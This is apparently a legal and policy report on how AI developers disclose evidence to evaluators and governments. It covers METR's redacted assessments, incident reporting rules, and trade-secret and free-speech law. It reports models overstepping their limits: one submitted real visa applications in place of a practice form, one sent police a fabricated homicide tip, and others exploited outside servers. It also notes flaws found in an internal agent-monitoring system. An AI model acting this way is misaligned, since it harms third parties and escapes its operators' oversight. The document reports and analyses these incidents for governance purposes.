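The redactions also make it harder to judge METR. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly because nobody can otherwise tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticised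 redactions. Readers have to take more of the estimate on trust than they should, though neither point suggests that it is wrong.

Anthropic's reports hadn't justified that trust on this subject. METR's (2026) review of the February risk report found the evidence on automated research inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from outside the report. METR had a milder complaint about the August report, whose public wording on the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had described the acceleration as a factor of roughly two.

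The factor of two matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

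In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The news may have appeared in these filings because a company selling shares has to warn investors about risks.

### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator to whom a developer gives access to its internal systems or staff under an agreement. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

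The terms vary a good deal. For comparison, the table includes an older kind of review, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes carried out for METR before the October announcement (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

| Arrangement | What the assessor can see | What the company can hold back from publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's older-style review of Anthropic's August report | The internal version of the report | Anything, including the whole review; it made no redactions |
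| METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace | Internal data and interviews | Any non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |
| Six METR staff with employee-like access at Anthropic | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | It can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Confidential information; it can also ask for delays |

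This kind of access can reveal problems that no test of a finished model would. Bot Mutiny notes that after a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system the company used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its live systems, though METR hadn't verified this.

Under these arrangements, the public gets a report and the assessor gets to look at the evidence. Officials can read the public report, but neither company is publicly known to have agreed that assessors will pass the redacted parts to a government. Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena METR's full report, which suggests that he didn't think Congress had a copy.

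Such a subpoena would be easier to write than the one for Larkspur's test results, which missed L5 because the official didn't know to ask about it. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, and a congressional lawyer could almost copy the subpoena's requests from the list of what it couldn't.

### What OpenAI's loss record revealed

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he acknowledged that this would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more important. He proposed loss as a measure that developers could use to compare models.

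Pretraining loss, which OpenAI reports as "log-perplexity", measures how well a model predicts text before it goes through the later stages of training. The developer shows the model text it hasn't seen and records the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69.

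overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column below converts them into probabilities, using the geometric mean.

| Model or range | Loss | Probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

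The differences in loss between models look small, but the dates reveal a change in pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses OpenAI's data on 13 models, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The new trend could easily break, though, because it is based on less than a year of models.

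Before this, outsiders had to rely on release dates and test scores. Epoch AI found that three of four public measures showed progress speeding up, apparently because of reasoning models, but it couldn't determine a precise rate. Test scores reflect both pretraining and later training, while loss leaves out the later reinforcement learning. The new record therefore showed that progress in pretraining had also sped up, which outsiders couldn't have established from the scores. OpenAI's chart also included one internal model.

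Outsiders still don't know why the loss fell faster. OpenAI might have trained with far more computing power, found better methods, or both. Raschka wanted to see the same chart plotted against training operations, but OpenAI didn't publish those numbers. They would largely answer the question, just as the two figures together revealed Larkspur's saving. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought that more efficient use of compute was a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

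Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that developers rarely share this kind of data and that he was "responding in kind". A developer can apparently decide a fact is safe to publish once a rival has published the same thing. Comparing the two companies is hard because a loss figure depends on the text used to measure it.

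### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before they told the public. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

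The public doesn't know when officials first heard of the discovery, whether they received the full mathematics or a summary, or whether they could use the models themselves. Somebody in government probably saw much of the mathematics, since The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

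In this case, the companies withheld methods of attacking cryptography, not methods of training a model. Officials could have received all of the mathematics and still known nothing about how either company built the model that found it, or how soon a better model would follow.

### Does secrecy from rivals justify secrecy from governments?

Developers have a good case for keeping their methods from the public. Larkspur's data mix might fit on one page, and a competitor that read it would save $100 million on its next model. A foreign intelligence service would gain even more if its country were short of chips. Publishing a method gives it to everyone at once, and the developer can't take it back.

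The American government doesn't compete with Larkspur, so the commercial argument applies to it only if officials leak. They might, since some will later work for AI companies, just as METR's staff get offers from them. Spies can also steal secrets from whoever holds them. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data in May. It believes they got no sensitive information but considered both incidents near-misses. A government department that collected every developer's secrets would be a far more attractive target.

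This is a strong reason not to send training recipes to the US government, but a weak reason to tell it nothing. Officials usually need to know only how large an improvement is and how fast research is moving, and neither would let a thief build a model. They might occasionally need the method, for example to judge whether a rival state could work around a shortage of chips. They could then read it at the company's offices on the company's computers, much as METR's staff do at Anthropic.

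METR's access also makes it hard for Anthropic to argue that its figures are too sensitive for any outsider to see. METR is a small team working under agreed terms, but a government can also limit access to a few people with security clearances and hold them to strict terms. The cryptography statement shows that both companies will trust officials with something they consider too dangerous to publish.

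The more important difference is that the government can restrict a developer's models, as it did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and METR can't. A developer's fear of such restrictions is understandable, but it is unrelated to protecting trade secrets.

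## Must a developer tell Washington when a model causes an incident?

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. Metz (2024) reported in the New York Times that the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The public learned of the theft from the Times about 15 months later. OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they didn't consider the theft a threat to national security, and the company didn't tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

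Federal law doesn't generally require the victim of a crime to report it. The executives may have been right about the hacker, but the FBI is much better than they are at finding out who a hacker works for. Some algorithmic secrets are also short enough to state in a sentence, and a staff forum is a likely place to find one.

By 2026 developers had a new kind of incident to report, in which their own models got into other people's systems. In October the White House announced that companies had to disclose such incidents, but it has not announced a law, rule or penalty to back this up.

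### What Anthropic disclosed

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real form. The department processed none of the applications.

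Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page had a tip form. The model claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the page didn't contain one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip went to spam, and nobody investigated it.

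Late on 9 October, Anthropic published a report on the tip and several other incidents, including models exploiting software flaws on outside servers. The company also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

| What the model did | When | When Anthropic found out | When Anthropic told those affected |
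|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted one visa application | May | Late September | 8 October |
| Sent a false homicide tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October |
| Submitted 19 more visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October |

Philadelphia police called the delay of about two months "unacceptable". For most of that time, Anthropic didn't know about the tip. Anthropic took roughly four months to notice the visa application from May, then one to two and a half weeks to tell the State Department. A rule requiring companies to report within days of discovery would therefore have informed authorities only slightly sooner. Such a rule also gives companies a reason not to look very hard, since a developer with poor monitoring will have less to report.

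### Did the White House create a legal duty?

The Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic five days after its formation was announced on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The force's leaders wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. They added that this "is not optional" and called it "a critical national security obligation". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed their statement in full.

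The instruction was a change of tone, and Gold described it as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. Ten days earlier, the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

But the force's leaders can't create a legal duty without authority from Congress, and their statement cited no statute or regulation. It mentioned only the force's creation and a memorandum of understanding with the developers. The memorandum is apparently the Accord, which doesn't require companies to report anything to the government. Curi and colleagues also noted that the statement didn't specify how the government would enforce the requirement or what penalties it would impose.

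A government lawyer could try to defend the instruction under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which might be worded broadly enough to cover a public statement. But the Act requires the scope and purpose of an inquiry to be defined, and nobody had defined them. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove that a company willfully disobeyed section 705 when nobody had told it that the section applied.

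A developer that ignored the statement would therefore probably break no law, but it would take a risk. The government had already used export controls against two of Anthropic's models in June, and one of the force's leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Lying to a federal official about an incident can also be a crime, even when staying silent is legal.

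The statement was also too vague to work as a rule. It didn't define an incident or name an office to receive reports. It demanded disclosure "immediately" but didn't specify whether that meant after the event, the first suspicion or an investigation.

### What will the reporting system cover?

The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Citing a White House account, Stan reports that the force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. It did agree to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, with a part on "model control and accountability".

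Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the force's leaders, is responsible for building the reporting system. It should give officials early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. He was still working on the procedures with AI companies in mid-November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news page.

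Some of the details may come from guidance that three federal agencies published the day after the charter meeting. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The ninth is "Notify Government". The agencies due to receive information about incidents were therefore describing notification as voluntary a week after the White House had called it "not optional".

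The guidance supplies the definition that the White House statement lacked. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that didn't become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

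The visa applications fit this definition well, because the model was supposed to use a practice form and submitted a real one. The homicide tip is harder to classify, because Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the model had done what it was told, on a badly chosen page. The better reading is that lying to the police broke an implicit limit, which the definition covers. But the company would decide which reading to use, and officials couldn't challenge that decision if they never received a report.

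The definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an attacker. If a criminal tricks a model into breaking into a bank, the agencies don't count it as a control incident, because the trick is the primary cause. Michael's system is supposed to cover jailbreaks, so it may fill this gap. It may also cover something like the 2023 theft from OpenAI, in which no model misbehaved. The statement of 9 October probably wouldn't cover such a theft, since it concerned incidents involving companies' models.

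### Don't companies already have to report cyberattacks?

Some developers must report these incidents to the federal government, but the existing federal rules mostly concern companies that suffer an attack. The guidance distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target.

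The broadest federal rule comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. It will require companies in critical industries to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA must issue a final rule before these duties apply, and it has already missed its statutory deadline. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reported that in late September the National Cyber Director was still explaining how the final rule would fit with existing requirements.

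CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered companies above a certain size in 16 sectors, including information technology, so the largest AI developers would probably qualify. But they would have to report only incidents they experienced themselves.

| Source of the duty | If someone breaks into the developer | If the developer's model breaks into someone else |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 Act, if the final rule resembles the proposal | Report to CISA within 72 hours if the incident is substantial | The victim may have to report; the developer probably doesn't |
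| The securities rule of 2023, for listed companies | Disclose within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors | Usually nothing |
| Standard cyber clause in defence contracts | Report within 72 hours if it affects systems that hold protected defence information, among other cases | Usually nothing |
| White House statement of 9 October 2026 | Unclear | Disclose "immediately", with no stated penalty |

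When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, any report under the 2022 Act would have come from Hugging Face. But a victim can report an intrusion only if it notices it, and even then it may not know that an AI model was responsible. The police in Philadelphia, for example, received the false tip in July but had no way of knowing where it came from.

California requires developers to report some incidents, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that state officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, although OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union. It adds that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by developers, victims and government evaluators.

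The White House has also left CISA out of the Super Intelligence Force, even though CISA is writing the 2022 Act's reporting rule. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

### Does fear of lawsuits keep companies quiet?

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information to build a case. The administration has made the problem worse by relying on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, adds that experts doubt whether existing American law covers rogue agents. This gives lawyers another reason to advise silence, because a company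 can't tell what liability an admission would create.

Suppose that during a test one of Larkspur's models breaks into a hospital's network, and the hospital doesn't notice. Larkspur expects to pay $50 million in claims and legal costs if the incident comes out, and thinks there is a one in ten chance that it will. Reporting the incident therefore costs $50 million, while staying silent costs $5 million on average. A fine for concealment would have to reach $450 million to make the two options equally expensive:

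0.1 × ($50 million + $450 million) = $50 million.

Legal protection has to cut the cost of reporting much further if companies face no fine for silence. In an example with invented figures, if protection cut that cost to $20 million, a $150 million fine would be enough to give a company a financial reason to report. Without a fine, protection would have to bring the cost below $5 million. Companies also have other reasons to report, including conscience and a wish to keep officials' trust. Anthropic came forward in October without facing any known fine for silence.

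In November, Trump's AI task force urged agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies newsletter relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The task force met on the 12th to discuss how to get critical infrastructure companies to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). It argued that existing cybersecurity standards may be out of date as attackers' AI improves.

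Emergent described the recommendation as protection for AI companies, which would include a developer whose model caused the harm. The other two accounts described it as protection for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks, and they are probably right, since the meeting dealt with sectors such as banking and energy. On that reading, a hospital that reported an intrusion by Larkspur's model could get leniency for its own weak security. Larkspur would get none for reporting that intrusion, and would be protected only if it were attacked itself.

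Even for victims, the protection is limited, because it is advice to federal agencies about their own enforcement and doesn't stop a patient or a state from suing. A separate 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyber threats is due to expire in December, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

The main objection to protecting companies that report is that it can excuse negligence. If Larkspur had run its test without any monitoring, a promise of immunity would have let it escape the consequences by reporting the incident, and left the hospital to pay for the repairs. Requiring good faith wouldn't prevent this, because a careless company can still report honestly.

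Congress found a reasonable compromise in the 2022 Act, which keeps a company's report out of evidence in court but still lets people sue over the incident and prove it in other ways. A similar rule for AI developers would let the hospital recover its losses without making Larkspur's report the best evidence against the company. Larkspur would still have some reason to stay silent, since a victim who hears about an incident can look for other evidence. Keeping reports confidential would reduce that risk, but the force told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Victims need to know what happened to them, so a developer that reports an incident can't expect to keep it secret from the people most likely to sue.

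## Does trade-secret law allow a developer to refuse?

Developers often call their methods and computing figures trade secrets, but this seldom gives them a legal reason to keep the information from the government. American trade-secret law punishes people who steal or misuse a secret, but it gives the owner no general right to refuse a lawful demand from an official. Without such a demand, a company needs no legal reason to stay silent. When OpenAI published its loss record in November 2026 without the number of training operations, it didn't have to claim that the number was a trade secret, because no rule required it to publish the number.

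### What counts as a trade secret?

The federal definition of a trade secret covers almost any business, scientific or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must be worth money because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. State definitions are similar.

The data mix that made training cheaper for Larkspur, the imaginary developer, is a trade secret if only twenty employees can open the file and all of them have signed confidentiality agreements. It stops being one as soon as the chief scientist describes it in a conference talk. Some of Larkspur's other information is harder to classify.

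| What Larkspur knows | Trade secret? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An unpublished training method | Yes | A rival could use it to save money |
| The weights of a closed model | Yes | A rival could run the model without paying to train it |
| The size of a planned training run | Probably, for a while | Rivals could plan around it, but it matters less once the model is out |
| The existence of an unreleased model | Possibly | It shows how far ahead Larkspur is, until Larkspur announces the model |
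| Safety test results | Some of them | Details of safeguards could help a rival, but a bad score mostly embarrasses Larkspur |
| An incident | Mostly not | A rival gains little it can use, and the victims may already know |

A chemical company would have a stronger trade-secret claim to its safety results than Larkspur would to its test scores. In the 1980s, Monsanto persuaded the government to accept that much of its pesticide safety data contained trade secrets. Competitors could have used that data to register their own pesticides. AI developers don't need to register their models, so a rival would gain less from Larkspur's scores.

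### Who has to respect the secret?

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner can sue someone who gets a secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, or who uses it knowing that it came from such a person. A competitor that works out the same method independently isn't liable. Owners who suspect misuse often struggle to prove it. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed xAI's suit in June 2026 because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

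The 2016 Act doesn't prohibit otherwise lawful activity by a government body. Two older cases about aerial photographs show how differently the law can treat private parties and the government. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that photographers who flew over a half-built DuPont plant, for a client they wouldn't name, had used improper means to get at its secrets. In 1986 the Supreme Court considered a similar case, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had hired an aerial photographer after Dow Chemical refused to let EPA inspectors in. Dow argued that trade-secret law would have stopped a competitor from taking the pictures. The Court ruled against Dow, holding that rules about competitors didn't limit the government's power to investigate.

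A company also cannot defeat a subpoena just by showing that the documents contain secrets. The Supreme Court noted in 1979 that trade secrets have no absolute privilege like the one protecting a client's conversations with a lawyer. Judges usually protect a genuine secret by limiting who may see it.

The 2016 Act protects an employee who reveals a secret to an official in confidence, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It might not protect an engineer who told the Commerce Department about L5, Larkspur's unreleased model, because keeping L5 secret breaks no federal law.

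### Why do companies hesitate to share?

A company that volunteers a secret can weaken its own legal position, even if the law can't stop officials from demanding that secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court's decision on the pesticide data, Justice Blackmun wrote that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no obligation to keep it confidential loses the property right in it. Larkspur could argue that federal employees always have such an obligation, but its lawyers would much prefer a signed confidentiality agreement.

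Contracts can also limit voluntary disclosure. Larkspur may have promised a data supplier or a chipmaker to keep their dealings confidential, and such promises commonly exempt disclosures required by law but not voluntary ones. A company may therefore find it easier to answer a legal demand than a request it is free to refuse.

Companies also worry that an agency might release what they give it. Competitors can request records from federal agencies, just as journalists can, and a developer that hands over its data mix wants to know how the agency would respond to such a request.

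### What protects a secret once the government has it?

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, trade secrets they learned on the job. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Blackmun noted that the Act covers official releases approved by an agency head as well as leaks. But he concluded that it is "not a guarantee of confidentiality", because it prohibits only unauthorised disclosure and Congress can permit a release by passing another law.

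The other main protection is exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The exemption allows agencies to withhold trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that they obtained from a person and that is privileged or confidential. For decades, most courts treated information as confidential only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

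The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The shops met both conditions, so the newspaper didn't get the figures.

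The decision helps AI developers a good deal. Larkspur would only have to show that it keeps the size of its last training run private and that officials promised to do the same. It wouldn't have to prove that a rival could profit from knowing the figure, which might require testimony from competing experts. A careful company gets the officials' promise in writing, because the Court left open whether information qualifies without one.

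Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act, however, bars agency employees from releasing most of this information without authority. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies must generally notify a company before releasing material it has marked confidential. The company can then object, and can sue to stop the release if the agency goes ahead.

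CAISI's own test results are a harder case. When government testers discover that a model can design a pathogen, they have produced the information themselves, so a court might not accept that they obtained it from the developer. Officials could probably classify the most dangerous findings, but a result that is only embarrassing might have less protection than the developer expects.

None of these rules helps much once a secret is out. A contractor for the tax authorities got a five-year prison sentence in 2024 for leaking the tax returns of Donald Trump and thousands of wealthy Americans, but newspapers had already published what he took. Hackers can also steal secrets without an insider's help. In 2023 a group linked to China broke into the email account of the Commerce Secretary, whose department was given the job of collecting reports from AI developers later that year.

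Agencies can also lawfully share trade secrets. The pesticide statute in the Monsanto case let the EPA give product formulas to any federal agency it consulted and reveal them at public hearings when its work required this. CAISI brings in experts from other agencies to test models, so what a developer tells the Commerce Department may reach several others. Agencies can't use exemption 4 to withhold information from Congress, whose members have broad constitutional protection for what they reveal in debate. A promise of confidentiality therefore protects a developer better if it covers everyone who may receive the information.

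### When does disclosure become a taking?

The Fifth Amendment prohibits the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Monsanto relied on this when it challenged how the EPA handled its data.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million developing the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress changed the rules to let the EPA use one company's data to judge a competitor's application, in some cases only if the competitor offered to pay. The EPA could also disclose most safety data to the public. Monsanto argued that both practices took its property.

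The Supreme Court first had to decide whether the data were property. State law usually defines property, and Missouri, where Monsanto was based, treated trade secrets as property. The Court therefore held that the Fifth Amendment protected Monsanto's data to the extent that they were trade secrets under Missouri law.

The Court then asked whether the government had taken Monsanto's trade secrets. Courts usually consider the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations", roughly what the owner could fairly count on when it invested. The Court found these expectations decisive, and they depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each piece of data.

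| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose data that Monsanto had marked as trade secrets, if the EPA agreed that they were | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Only limited secrecy, with most safety data open to disclosure | No |

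The same kind of data could therefore have complete protection or almost none, depending on when the company submitted them. If the government had promised confidentiality, it had to compensate the company for breaking that promise. Once Congress had warned companies that the EPA might disclose their data, a company that submitted them anyway had little basis for a claim.

The Court also held that any taking was for a public use, since Congress wanted to avoid duplicated research and bring products to market sooner. Finally, it held that the lower court should not have blocked the programme, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. This last holding is the least favourable to developers, because even a company with a perfect claim would normally be compensated only after its secret was published.

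The ruling applies less clearly to AI, though. Monsanto lost on its later data partly because it had submitted them voluntarily "in exchange for the economic advantages of a registration". A frontier developer needs no registration, so a law that forced it to publish its methods would give it nothing in return. The Supreme Court similarly declined in 2015 to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit like Monsanto's permits. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists.

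More recently, drug companies have been less successful. Oregon requires them to report their costs, profits and reasons for large price rises to a state agency, which may publish trade secrets only if the public interest requires it. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025), an appeals court rejected the industry's claim that any such publication would be a taking. By the end of 2023, companies had made more than 10,500 trade-secret claims, and the agency hadn't disclosed any of the information those claims covered.

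Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, compares the Oregon law's effects to corporate espionage. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the state has not published any of the secrets. But a company has reason to dislike a promise of confidentiality that an official can withdraw, even if no official has done so yet.

On 22 June 2026, the Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views on whether it should take up the case. One of the questions, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack a reasonable expectation that their trade secrets will stay secret. The answer would matter to AI developers, though for now they could argue that their industry isn't highly regulated.

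### Can a company object on free-speech grounds?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and companies can invoke it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the result depends heavily on which of three tests a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, allows the government to require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures if they are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome.

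xAI is testing these rules in California. A law called AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary covers twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there is and whether the developer cleaned it. xAI called this a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It sued on 29 December 2025 and published a brief summary of its own the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI have published theirs, as LawAI, a legal research institute, notes.

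On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the takings claim failed because xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets can be valuable, but hadn't alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. A company that wants a court to protect a secret has to identify it with some precision, if necessary in a sealed filing.

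xAI's speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models on the market, and applied intermediate scrutiny. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his conclusion that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not that it was likely to win.

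xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. The company wants strict scrutiny and California wants the lenient test. One of the judges asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court hadn't ruled by 28 November, and the duty to publish remained in force. The judges are deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the lawsuit, but a broad opinion on free speech could threaten disclosure laws in other states too, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns.

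Bernal's reasoning would be hard to apply to a model that nobody can buy, such as L5. California could defend requiring a summary of Grok's training data on the ground that it helps Grok's customers. A state that ordered Larkspur to publish facts about L5 would need some other justification, and a court might well apply strict scrutiny.

Confidential reports to officials are much easier to defend. Bernal distinguished them from statements a company must make to the public. In the Ninth Circuit, according to Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you*, a duty to report to the government faces strict scrutiny only if it requires a political or ideological statement. Confidential reports also serve a different purpose from public statements. An official may need to know about L5 because the public can't see it.

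However, the same court blocked a California law that required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children, even though the law kept those assessments confidential. The court objected that the law made businesses give opinions about harmful content. An AI reporting law would therefore be less likely to be blocked if it required companies to report how many operations a training run took, or what score a model got on a test, than if it required them to estimate how likely their model was to cause a catastrophe.

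### A regulator asks for the data mix

Suppose Congress creates a federal regulator with the power to demand information about training methods and a duty to keep it confidential. The regulator hears that Larkspur has found a way to train models cheaply. It wants to know whether a rival state short of chips could do the same, so it demands "all documents concerning training methods".

Larkspur can contest the breadth of this demand, which would cover years of engineers' messages. It can also offer less sensitive information, such as how many operations its old and new recipes need. Those figures would show the size of the saving, but the regulator has to know what is in the data mix to judge whether another country could obtain the right data. A judge would probably narrow the demand to documents about the mix and then enforce it.

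Arguing that the demand unconstitutionally takes Larkspur's property or compels its speech wouldn't help much. Nobody is publishing the mix, so Larkspur keeps its advantage over competitors and the government has probably taken nothing. The regulator is asking for facts, not opinions, and only officials will read them. Both arguments would be much stronger if the regulator had ordered Larkspur to post the mix on its website.

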